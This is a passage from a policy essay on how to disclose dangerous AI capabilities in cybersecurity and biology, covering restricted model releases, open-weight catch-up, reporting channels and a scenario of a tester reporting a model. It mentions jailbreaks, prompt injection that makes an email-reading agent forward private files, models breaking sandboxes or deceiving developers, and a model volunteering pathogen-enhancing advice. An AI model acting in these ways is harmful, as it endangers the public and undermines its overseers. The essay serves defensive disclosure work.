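Anthropic loosened the restriction in stages. On 2 June, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported an expansion to about 200 organisations. A week later, Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model for general use that blocked risky cyber work. In August, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code and suggest patches, but they couldn't give it their own instructions. Anthropic reasoned that misuse is most likely when someone can steer the model directly, and much less likely when they only receive a patch.

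By November the two product lines, Fable and Mythos, shared one model. Anthropic offers Fable to everyone, with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and Mythos to organisations that pass a check (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). This tiers access to a capability, whereas the Paraphrase Project tiered access to data. The weakness is that a serious enough flaw in Fable's safeguards would give the public capabilities that Anthropic meant to keep for vetted users.

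The US government seems to have feared something like this in June. Hersman (2026) recounts in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* that the government forced Anthropic to take down Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 12 June, three days after Fable's announcement. Anthropic disputed the decision and called the trigger a narrow jailbreak. It restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government. The episode shows that a developer can withdraw a hosted model within days, which nobody could have done with open weights.

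OpenAI made a similar decision about Astra. In August, before the model's release, the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached it. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. In one test, which used flaws that were already public, Astra also found and exploited two new ones, which OpenAI began reporting to the maintainers.

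OpenAI planned to release Astra to the public with its advanced cyber skills restricted. A small group of testers would get those skills first, followed by users of Daybreak Blue, part of the company's programme for vetted defenders. In November OpenAI gave a few customers GPT-6 Cyber, a model specialised in finding and exploiting flaws. The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating* reports that the model helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI had sent maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) cites a TechCrunch report that the Linux work cost $1.2 million. That is less than $1,300 per flaw, which would also be cheap for a criminal group.

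Both companies could give defenders a useful head start because the harm would come through software. A capability that finds thousands of flaws also reveals them to the people who can fix them, even if Anthropic's partners and the volunteers who maintain free software can't keep up with the volume.

### What a four-month lead buys

Epoch estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. Mother Jones puts the lag at 6 to 12 months. A general estimate may not hold for a particular skill, so the cyber evidence is worth checking separately.

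Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models and supports them, thinks the open-weight model GLM-5.3 reached the level of Mythos Preview. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), he implies that its weights were public by about early September, five months after Anthropic's announcement. He cites a test in which Epoch used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. That is a serious result for a model anyone can download, although an attacker would still have to lure people to the site.

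GLM-5.3 did less well in *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?*, a test by the security company Hacktron. Hacktron gave five models a working attack on PHP, the language behind most of the world's websites, and asked them to adapt it to a realistic target on an isolated network. Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about three and a half hours and GPT-5.6 Sol in just over six. GLM-5.3 got part of the way but had not finished after more than 20 hours, and two other open-weight models failed at the first step. The test covered only one attack on one target, so it can't show how long the lag is. But it suggests that open models can match the older closed ones at finding flaws and still be much worse at the rest of an attack.

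The same PHP flaws show how much time defenders need. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* relays an account of how researchers at the company Calif found them in early August, partly with OpenAI's models. Other people had noticed some of the underlying problems in 2024 but thought them too complicated to exploit. The patch came out on 21 October, about 11 weeks after the discovery. In the meantime, OpenAI and the security company Wiz each found the flaws independently.

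Sundararajan's *Black October* reports that details of the attack leaked before the patch was ready. Decoy computers at Amazon recorded attempted attacks about four days before the announcement, according to Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild*, and attempts rose into the millions soon after it. More than five million internet addresses run PHP, many on old versions that may never receive a patch. Even so, nobody had reported a mass compromise by late October. Hacktron suggests this is partly because the attack has to be adapted to each target, and partly because requests to the models best at adapting it are recorded, along with who made them.

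Suppose a developer discovers a capability on the day it first appears, and open models match it four months later. A software vendor that takes 90 days to write a patch leaves its customers about 30 days to install it. A large company that takes five months to turn a private report into a working fix is exposed for one month. If the capability helps someone make a pathogen, and a treatment takes three years to develop, people are exposed for the last 32 of those 36 months. If the developer takes two months to notice the capability, each of them has two months less to prepare.

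Rivals can also shorten the lead by distillation, training their own model on the outputs of a better one. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI is seeing more groups attempt this. Releasing a safeguarded version to everyone gives those groups more outputs to train on, so the timing of a public release affects how long the restricted skills stay restricted.

### When the capability is biological

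When the dangerous capability is biological, a developer has the same options for its own model but fewer people to warn. Fable's safeguards block most biology research tasks and pass the requests to an older model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Scientists who need broader access can apply for Mythos through a separate verification programme. Blocking most biology tasks to stop a few dangerous requests is a blunt method, but Anthropic has been refining it. The company says that in early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than the previous version without becoming easier to misuse.

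Developers publish much less about biological tests than about cyber ones. In its April announcement, Anthropic said which programs had contained flaws, how old the flaws were and what an attacker could have done with them. For biology, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports a score of 85.1% for designing proteins that attach to a chosen target, a skill that drug companies want, but no score for a harmful task.

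This difference is mostly reasonable. The OpenBSD flaw is convincing evidence because specialists can check it, and the patch makes it fairly safe to describe. Equally convincing evidence that a model can help make a biological weapon would be working instructions, which no patch could make safe to publish. Developers therefore publish scores and conclusions without the data, as Anthropic did in 2023. This leaves people who don't trust the developer in the same position as Thorstad, so the case for independent reviewers is much stronger for biological capabilities than for cyber capabilities.

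The scores themselves can mislead. Hersman, a former head of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, cites a 2025 benchmark on which AI models outperformed 94% of expert virologists. She says it measures knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon. The laboratory trial that summer suggests anyone who saw only the benchmark would probably have overestimated how much the models could help an amateur.

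Hersman expects a "Bio Mythos" moment, when a model passes a developer's threshold for biological weapons, perhaps by giving substantial help to a state with moderate resources. She thinks that moment will be more confused than the cyber version. Cyber attacks are common, so people know roughly how a capability turns into harm, whereas biological attacks are rare and governments keep much of what they know about them secret. Anthropic could give Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that could each fix something. A developer with an equally alarming biological result could tell DNA synthesis companies, some government agencies and perhaps a few drug developers.

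Some of those could still make use of a four-month lead, as the quick first patch for redesigned ricin showed. But the Paraphrase team needed about nine months to tell the industry's main consortium about the vulnerability, so a four-month lead would have run out before most companies heard about it.

The two questions, who controls the model and where the harm would fall, suggest different practices for different findings:

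| Finding | If the harm comes through software | If the harm comes through biology |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard flaw in a hosted model | Coordinated disclosure with a short deadline | Coordinated disclosure of the flaw, without the answers it produced |
| Dangerous capability in a hosted or unreleased model | A head start for software vendors, then wider access with safeguards | Long-term tiered access, with published scores and independent review |
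| Dangerous capability in released open weights | A brief private warning to vendors, then publication | A private warning to selected defenders, and a public summary without the method |
| Method that makes many models more dangerous | Early notice to developers, then publication if they or users can respond | A decision before the research begins, and very limited sharing afterwards |

A jailbreak that produces dangerous biological advice calls for both the computer security and biosecurity models. The finder should tell the developer quickly, since the developer may be able to block the jailbreak within days. The finder can later explain how the jailbreak worked, but should treat the advice it produced as a biologist would treat a dangerous result.

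If the same jailbreak works on open-weight models, the fix protects only users of hosted models, and publishing the wording would help people misuse models that nobody can update. A finder can test for this before agreeing on a publication date with the developer.

### GPT-2, Grover and the borrowed argument

AI researchers had a version of this dispute in 2019, when the dangerous capability was generating text. In February OpenAI announced GPT-2 but held back the larger versions because it worried people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news. A team at the University of Washington then built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, so researchers could study the threat and develop defences. The team published the code, emailed the weights of the larger versions to researchers who asked, and released them to everyone several months later.

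Shevlane and Dafoe show how much the supporters of publication relied on arguments from computer security. The Grover team argued that malicious people could easily build their own model, that defenders needed to understand the attack, and that security through obscurity doesn't work. Richard Socher, Salesforce's chief scientist, had criticised OpenAI for delaying the release of GPT-2, arguing that such models weren't dangerous. When his own team published one, he said that they were dangerous and should be made accessible for that reason, as in information security. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, objected that OpenAI had delayed for several months, when software flaws are often kept private for only about one month.

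Shevlane and Dafoe answered that software can be patched, but AI is often used to exploit ordinary social life. For example, criminals had already used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. Recognising people by voice is a useful habit that no update can replace. Warning people about fake text might also make them distrust true text.

Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that automatic detection would solve the problem of fake articles and voices. The Grover team built a detector, but the fake articles that got past it were harder to catch afterwards unless the detector could train on many new examples. Catching artificial voices would mean monitoring telephone calls and sometimes flagging real people. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant share of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws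 does.

OpenAI's term for its 2019 policy, "responsible disclosure", also fit poorly. OpenAI could change GPT-2, but it was worried that readers would believe plausible text, and no company could patch that weakness. In April 2026 the weaknesses were in software, and Anthropic could give Mythos Preview to the companies responsible for that software. Computer security's practice therefore suits Mythos Preview better than it suited GPT-2.

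Events have weakened Shevlane and Dafoe's argument about cyber capabilities, since they considered digital systems the easiest to patch. Their argument still applies to imitation and persuasion, and even more strongly to biology.

Shevlane and Dafoe suggested that researchers prepare defensive tools to accompany a release and share some things only within a trusted group. Developers have since adopted some of their advice, whether or not they got it from the paper. Project Glasswing, for example, did both. Checking users' identities is more like a laboratory's control over who may handle a pathogen than like anything on Bugtraq.

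The Brown students were right that others would catch up, as GLM-5.3 apparently did in 2026, but a delay can still help because defenders can use the time. Shevlane and Dafoe also warn against considering only the most capable attackers. A government that wants to spread disinformation may be able to build its own model, but many smaller groups can't, and a delay holds those groups back.

### The case for open scrutiny

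Restricted access gives AI companies a power that people in security are not used to. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) says that advantage in cybersecurity used to come from talent, data and infrastructure, and now comes partly from being on a developer's list. In a paper for Aspen Digital, a technology policy programme, Vaibhav Garg and three colleagues at the American telecoms company Comcast argue that no developer knows enough about power grids, banks and telephone networks to choose well who gets access. A company that is left out can't tell whether the developer considered it unimportant or didn't know anyone there.

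They propose public rules, modeled on coordinated disclosure, for who qualifies for access, what users must do in return and how access widens over time. Comcast would presumably like early access itself, but the proposal is still sensible because the rules for choosing defenders reveal nothing that would help an attacker.

OpenAI has been less selective than Anthropic. In April 2026, it expanded its identity-verification programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders*. The Vanguard USA reports that some researchers still think restrictions on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Their complaint will get stronger if open-weight models get closer to the best closed ones, because attackers can use them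 without verification. For now, the Hacktron test suggests that people with access to the best closed models keep an advantage in the hardest work.

Lambert had made a bolder claim in an earlier post, writing that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos with open weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected more security incidents, but thought they would be an acceleration of existing trouble rather than a sudden change. His evidence was that little had happened in the month or so after GLM-5.3 came out. He contrasted his view with that of the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who had said that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster".

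After the PHP flaws and several other serious incidents in October, Lambert reconsidered the claim. He still largely stands by it but says he is nervous about it, and that "fine" understates the disruption for anyone who wasn't expecting a difficult period. He thinks people are good at muddling through such problems, and that open models help balance attack and defence.

He doesn't seem to address the fact that GLM-5.3 arrived after vendors had spent about five months using Mythos to find and fix their own flaws. We would expect a quiet September if the restricted release had worked, so it can't show what an open release in April would have done. It does count against the most alarming predictions about open models released after such a head start.

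Secrecy also makes developers' and governments' decisions hard to judge. Hersman writes that during the June takedown, industry and government had no shared facts and made up the rules as they went along. Outsiders could not tell whether the jailbreak was as narrow as Anthropic said. Publishing more evidence about a danger, as the Paraphrase team did in 2025, doesn't require publishing the weights of the model that poses it.

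Kaufman's example of prompt injection is probably the best argument for openness. An AI agent that reads someone's email, for instance, might obey a message telling it to forward private files. In 2023 he said that agents were by far the easiest automated systems for a stranger to attack. People had responded by warning others not to rely on agents, deploying few of them, trying hard to break them and making them more robust where they could. He thought this early scrutiny showed computer security's norms working well.

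Publishing prompt injection was right, even though it is a general method with no complete fix, which would normally be a reason for caution. The attack required only writing a sentence, so attackers would have thought of it quickly. Users who knew about the danger could protect themselves without a patch by limiting what their agents could read and do, much as a building manager could stop using master keys. Keeping the attack secret would mainly have encouraged people to trust agents sooner.

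The conditions Kaufman described are already changing. By September 2026, OpenAI was warning customers that its safety monitor might interrupt agents working for long periods, so some people were evidently leaving agents to work unattended. Someone who finds a new form of prompt injection today should probably notify developers privately before publishing it, which seemed less necessary when hardly anyone used agents.

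## How to report a dangerous AI capability

A dangerous capability is harder to report than a new prompt injection, because people outside the AI company may have to prepare for the harm, and the finder often does not know who they are.

In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) proposed a clearinghouse to connect people who find dangerous AI capabilities with people who can respond to them. They modelled it loosely on coordinated disclosure in computer security and refined it through interviews with 66 experts from governments, companies, universities and think tanks.

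### The clearinghouse proposal

O'Brien and colleagues use "dual-use capability" to mean roughly a dangerous capability, though the term also implies that defenders may want it. Their examples include helping non-experts make biological weapons, finding and exploiting flaws in many computer systems, and evading human control.

The finder of a dangerous capability, who may work for the developer, for a government or independently, sends a report to a coordinator, preferably an office of the US government. The coordinator identifies the kind of danger and forwards the report to a working group of defenders, which might include government agencies, AI companies and DNA synthesis companies. Each group handles one kind of danger under a lead agency, so a report about biology reaches everyone concerned at once. If a threat could kill hundreds of people, the President and the National Security Council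 coordinate the response.

O'Brien and colleagues estimated that 15 people and $8 million a year could handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. That is $8,000 to $80,000 per report, which seems cheap for a real warning but expensive for a false alarm. They expected most reports to come from the five to ten companies with the most advanced models.

They would sort the reports by adapting a system that CISA uses for software flaws, which gives an instruction, such as "track" or "act", instead of a score. The people using it would first have to agree on what the labels mean, because one might call a capability "high" if it could cause ten deaths and another only if it could cause a thousand. Several of the experts also wanted someone to watch for small improvements, because a system that responds only to sudden jumps could miss a danger that grows slightly with every release.

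The scheme works only if hostile people don't yet know about the capability, or can't yet use a model that has it. With open weights, defenders can only hope that nobody hostile has noticed the capability.

O'Brien and colleagues illustrate the process with two invented cases. In the cyber scenario, a developer discovers partway through training that its model can autonomously find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator, who tells CISA. CISA confirms the result and alerts the National Security Council, while the developer tightens security around the model. Government agencies then use the model to find flaws in several industries' systems so the flaws can be patched. A year later, a hostile country attacks with a similar model and achieves very little.

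Project Glasswing followed much of this procedure in 2026, except that Anthropic chose the defenders itself and announced the capability publicly on the first day. The defenders may also have had less time than in the scenario, if Lambert is right that an open-weight model caught up within about five months.

In the biological scenario, a design tool gets better at proposing workable viruses with each version. Before a release, academic testers find that it could speed up weapons work and produce designs that DNA screening would miss. (The Paraphrase team had found a similar gap in screening several months earlier, but its work was still confidential.) Others could build an equivalent tool within 6 to 12 months. The testers tell the developer, the developer tells the coordinator, and defence and health officials check the finding in a government laboratory.

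The officials then start on slower measures. They ask the developer to check who its users are, work with DNA companies on better screening, and explore whether the tool could help design vaccines. They might also require a signed certificate with each design, so that a DNA company could see what the user had asked the tool to make. The cyber scenario ends with a failed attack, but this one has no such ending, which is probably realistic.

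The laboratory check is the least convincing step. Making a dangerous design to see whether it works is the kind of experiment Lewis and colleagues would want someone to question beforehand. Testing harmless stand-ins, like the proteins Ikonomova and colleagues used, would be safer but less conclusive.

The proposal is also vague about when secrecy should end. O'Brien and colleagues want deadlines by which developers must report, but they also want defenders to have as much time as possible before the public is told. For a biological threat, that could mean withholding the information from the public indefinitely.

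### What survives of it

When O'Brien and colleagues wrote their proposal, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers of the most powerful models to send certain test results to the US Commerce Department. The proposal would have built on this requirement and given it a firmer legal basis. *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024), a shorter version for Congress, warned that the next administration might overturn the order. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. Congress doesn't appear to have created the proposed coordinator or working groups since.

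Kraprayoon and colleagues suggested some fallbacks. Companies could report voluntarily, under agreements that limit what agencies may do with the information. An independent body, such as the institute at Carnegie Mellon that houses CERT/CC, could act as coordinator. If the coordinator passed information between competing companies, those companies might need protection from antitrust law.

The nearest equivalent is an arrangement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This could get a warning from one developer to another quickly, but it covers only members. An outside finder can only ask a member to pass a report on, and may never learn whether it did.

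Many of the finders and defenders in the proposal therefore exist, but no single body has the job of connecting them.

### Flaws that are not security bugs

Security databases define a vulnerability as a weakness that harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a computer system. A model can explain how to make a toxin without leaking data or shutting down, so it may have no vulnerability by that definition.

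In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) use the word "flaw" for unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated purpose and limits. Under their proposal, the developer publishes the purpose and limits, and a finder submits examples of the model going outside them. If the developer rejects the report, the finder can appeal to an independent panel, which can examine the developer's confidential data without showing it to the finder. Such a panel would also suit a dispute about biology, where the evidence may be too dangerous to publish.

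People expect AI models to make some mistakes, so Cattell and colleagues don't want a report for each one. A single email that a spam filter misses isn't worth reporting, but an easy and reliable way to get past the filter is. They add that some mistakes are unacceptable even once, and giving detailed help with a biological weapon would surely be one of them.

Their definition suits jailbreaks better than dangerous capabilities. The design tool in O'Brien's scenario, for example, does what its makers intended, and does it better each time. A developer could also avoid most reports by stating that a model has no protections. O'Brien's scheme doesn't have this problem, because a finder can report a capability whether or not the developer intended it.

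Longpre and colleagues made a broader case for outside testers in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They asked developers to accept reports of many kinds of flaw, to promise not to sue testers who follow agreed rules, and to help build a system that sends each report to everyone the flaw affects. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends something similar and describes how the routing might work. For example, Meta could subscribe to every report tagged with its Llama 3.3 model, and a government agency to every report tagged as a cybersecurity problem.

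*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws. Only three allowed anonymous reports. The forms had from 7 to 53 questions, and there was little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw. Researchers had repeatedly asked the team where to report a flaw that affected several developers, and the answer was often to fill in several forms.

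The team built a single form, also called FLARE-AI, to connect these systems. It has six required questions, and the finder chooses which developers, agencies and databases receive the report. FLARE-AI doesn't keep a copy.

This is a clear improvement for an ordinary jailbreak. For a biological finding, the convenience is also a risk, because some possible recipients run public databases and any of them could leak. The form already stops people from submitting child sexual abuse material, which is illegal even to possess, and lists the authorities to contact instead. A similar warning about weapons information would be sensible. Until one is added, a finder can send a harmless summary widely and give the dangerous answer only to the developer.

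### Who may report what, and who must act

Developers' own programmes are the easiest to find, but most cover something narrower than a dangerous capability. Under its bug bounty policy of May 2026, Anthropic rewards people who find flaws in its code and infrastructure. The policy excludes jailbreaks and harmful answers, which the company asks people to email to a separate address. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, as it stood in December 2025, and its *Voluntary Commitments* give a different address from that one for these reports.

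Under its bounty policy, Anthropic also promises not to sue people who it decides, "in our sole determination", have researched and disclosed vulnerabilities in good faith. Since the policy excludes harmful answers, it isn't clear whether this promise protects someone who reports one. Anthropic also asks finders not to tell any third party about a vulnerability until it confirms in writing that they may, which could be a problem if a finder wants to tell a health agency.

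Anthropic has a separate bounty for jailbreaks, the *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. It covers universal jailbreaks that defeat the filters on models with the company's stronger safeguards. A universal jailbreak reliably gets a model to give forbidden answers, whatever the request.

OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* accepts reports of serious safety risks that aren't security vulnerabilities. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*, OpenAI may also consider flaws outside its listed categories if they lead directly to harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A dangerous capability may not meet that condition, because there may be no patch for it.

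Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns* reports that OpenAI has handled biological content separately, through private campaigns. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned one of these into a permanent programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Participants apply with their name, affiliation and experience, and sign a non-disclosure agreement. They win by finding a universal jailbreak that defeats a test OpenAI has set in advance. Someone who happens to find that a model helps with a dangerous task outside the test may have found something more important, but doesn't obviously qualify for a reward.

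A finder can report to a government institute, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute) or the UK's AI Security Institute. Both test models under voluntary agreements with developers. They may be able to judge a biological claim that an outsider can't, partly because they can draw on classified knowledge. But neither is a regulator, and a finder has no right to an answer from them.

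California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly replaces the lost federal duty. Developers of the most powerful models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. They must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The public can also report incidents to the office. However, an incident generally means that someone has been hurt or that a model has deceived its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A test showing only that a model could help make a weapon probably doesn't count as an incident.

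The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it as a way to comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Signatories must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. They must also revise their risk assessment if they have good reason to think their case for a model's safety no longer holds. A convincing report from an outsider could therefore oblige them to revise it before anyone is hurt.

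The code also protects some testers. Signatories promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators they give access to, provided the evaluators follow certain rules. They also promise not to delay publication by more than 30 working days, unless publication would materially increase the risk, as it often would with a biological finding. Someone who tests a model through an ordinary account may not have these protections.

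| Channel | Who may report | What it covers | Is the finder protected? | Must anyone act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's security bounty | Most members of the public | Code and infrastructure | Yes, if Anthropic accepts their good faith | Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days |
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Accepted applicants | Universal jailbreaks of a set test | Depends on the agreement they sign | No law requires it |
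| CERT/CC | Anyone | Vulnerabilities in any vendor's product | Not by CERT/CC | No, and it may decline the case |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities | Not outsiders | No law requires it |
| CAISI and the UK institute | Mainly developers, by agreement | Tests of capabilities and safeguards | No special protection | No |
| SB 53 | Developers must, and the public may | Critical safety incidents | Some employees | Developers must report |
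| EU code | Signatories | Serious incidents and changes in risk | Some outside evaluators | Signatories must report and reassess |

### A tester finds unexpected biological help

Suppose a microbiologist who tests models in her spare time asks a hosted model about an ordinary laboratory problem. Without being asked, the model suggests a change that she thinks would make a dangerous pathogen harder to treat, then offers to explain how to do it.

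She should stop before accepting the offer. Anthropic tells people who test its systems to do only what is "minimally required" to prove that a vulnerability exists, and she already has good evidence that the model doesn't refuse. A complete answer would make her report more convincing, but it would also leave her with a dangerous document. She certainly shouldn't test the advice in a laboratory, because verifying a capability can itself be a crime, as O'Brien and colleagues point out.

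She may wonder whether the advice was a fluke. She could ask her original, harmless question again in a new conversation, and stop if the same advice begins to appear. But if it doesn't appear, she has learned little. If the model gives the advice in one conversation out of ten, there is a 73% chance that it won't appear in any of three repeats. The developer can run the question hundreds of times under controlled conditions, so she should leave further testing to them.

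Next she writes down the details the developer will need to find the conversation: the model and version, the account, the time, and whether she used the website, an app or another company's product. Longpre and colleagues found that developers need these details but that most forms ask only for the model's name. She should do this promptly, because developers change hosted models without telling users, and the behaviour may disappear within a week.

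She also explains in general terms why the advice worried her, and says whether she thinks a textbook already contains it. She doesn't need to copy the advice itself if the developer can retrieve it from the account. She shouldn't paste it into another AI model for a second opinion, since that would give the information to another company.

She tells the developer first, because it can change every copy of the model. The developer's safety address is probably better than a bounty form, since another company often runs the bounty platform and its staff might see the details. In her first message, she reports that the model gave serious biological help unprompted, identifies the conversation and asks for a secure way to discuss it, leaving out all biological details. If she knows a senior biosecurity specialist, she could ask for advice on the same terms.

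Once the developer replies, she should ask whether it will check its other models and whether anyone else needs to know. Blocking the advice protects the developer's users. But if the advice is correct and new, drug developers or a health agency may need to know about it, because another model could produce it later. The developer is better placed than she is to contact them, and it can warn its competitors through the Frontier Model Forum.

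If nobody replies, she needs a deadline for telling another defender, not the public. After three working days she could try the developer's other addresses. After a week she could write to CAISI, the UK institute or CERT/CC. These intervals can be much shorter than those in software disclosure because each step stays private. If she sees signs that someone is already using the advice, she should go straight to the police. In the United States, every FBI field office has a coordinator for weapons of mass destruction.

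CERT/CC normally publishes after 45 days, so before she sends it any details, she should ask what it would do with a case that has no fix. She should also check whether she has agreed to any terms that forbid her from telling third parties, and ask the developer early for written permission to contact a named agency. If people are in immediate danger, she shouldn't wait for that permission.

The developer might reply that the advice is harmless. The developer may be right, since even an experienced microbiologist can misjudge a pathogen outside her speciality. If the explanation doesn't convince her, she has no appeals panel like the one Cattell and colleagues proposed. Her best option is probably to ask a government institute to look into it, because the institute can request access to the model and consult people who know more about weapons.

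After the developer fixes the problem, the researcher can say publicly that the model gave dangerous biological help, when she reported it and how long the fix took. She can also describe how the conversation began if the same approach doesn't work on other models. She should never publish the model's advice.

If the developer hasn't fixed the problem, even naming the model could do harm. Project Zero can name a product with an unpatched flaw because attackers still have to find the flaw. But anyone with an account could start asking the named model about biology. She might instead say publicly that a major developer has ignored a serious report for two months, and give the name privately to officials or legislators. This puts less pressure on the developer than naming it publicly, but doing that is hard to justify while the model still gives the advice.

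### If the finder works for the developer

An employee can usually find the right person to tell, but risks more by reporting. In 2024, O'Brien and colleagues wrote that employees of AI companies had no whistleblower protection for reporting dangerous capabilities, and that many had signed non-disclosure agreements.

SB 53 now protects some of them. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish these employees for telling a manager, the state's attorney general or a federal authority that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, provided they reasonably believe it. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The law may not cover contractors or engineers in other departments who notice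 a danger, and it doesn't protect disclosures to journalists.

In Europe, insiders can use a confidential tool that the AI Office opened in November 2025.

An employee should use the company's internal channel first, keep a dated record of doing so, and get legal advice before reporting outside the company. An outside report can leave out the model's design, training data and training methods. O'Brien and colleagues say a coordinator doesn't need these details, and including them could expose the employee to a trade-secret claim and help a rival build the same capability.

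### What each background gets wrong

A computer security researcher in the microbiologist's place would probably have kept testing the model. He might write a program that tries hundreds of versions of the question, to show that the problem is real and how far it extends. With a software bug, this kind of testing produces a demonstration that crashes his own copy of a program, but here it would produce a collection of dangerous answers, perhaps including some better than the model's first.

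He might then give the developer 90 days. If the only problem is a missing filter, that is enough time. If the advice reveals a weakness in existing treatments, defenders could need years. When the deadline arrived, he would have to either publish a threat that nobody could stop, or back down and make his next deadline less believable.

He could also close the case as soon as the model refused his question, even though someone who asked differently might still get the answer.

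A biosecurity researcher who gets dangerous advice from a model might tell nobody, or only a trusted colleague who can't change the model either. Keeping quiet can work for a laboratory result that few other people would ever reach, but a hosted model may give the same advice to somebody else the next day. If the model had a million biology conversations a month and one in 100,000 led to this advice, about ten people would receive it every month. Most would probably be as harmless as the researcher, but a short private message might have let the developer stop it within days.
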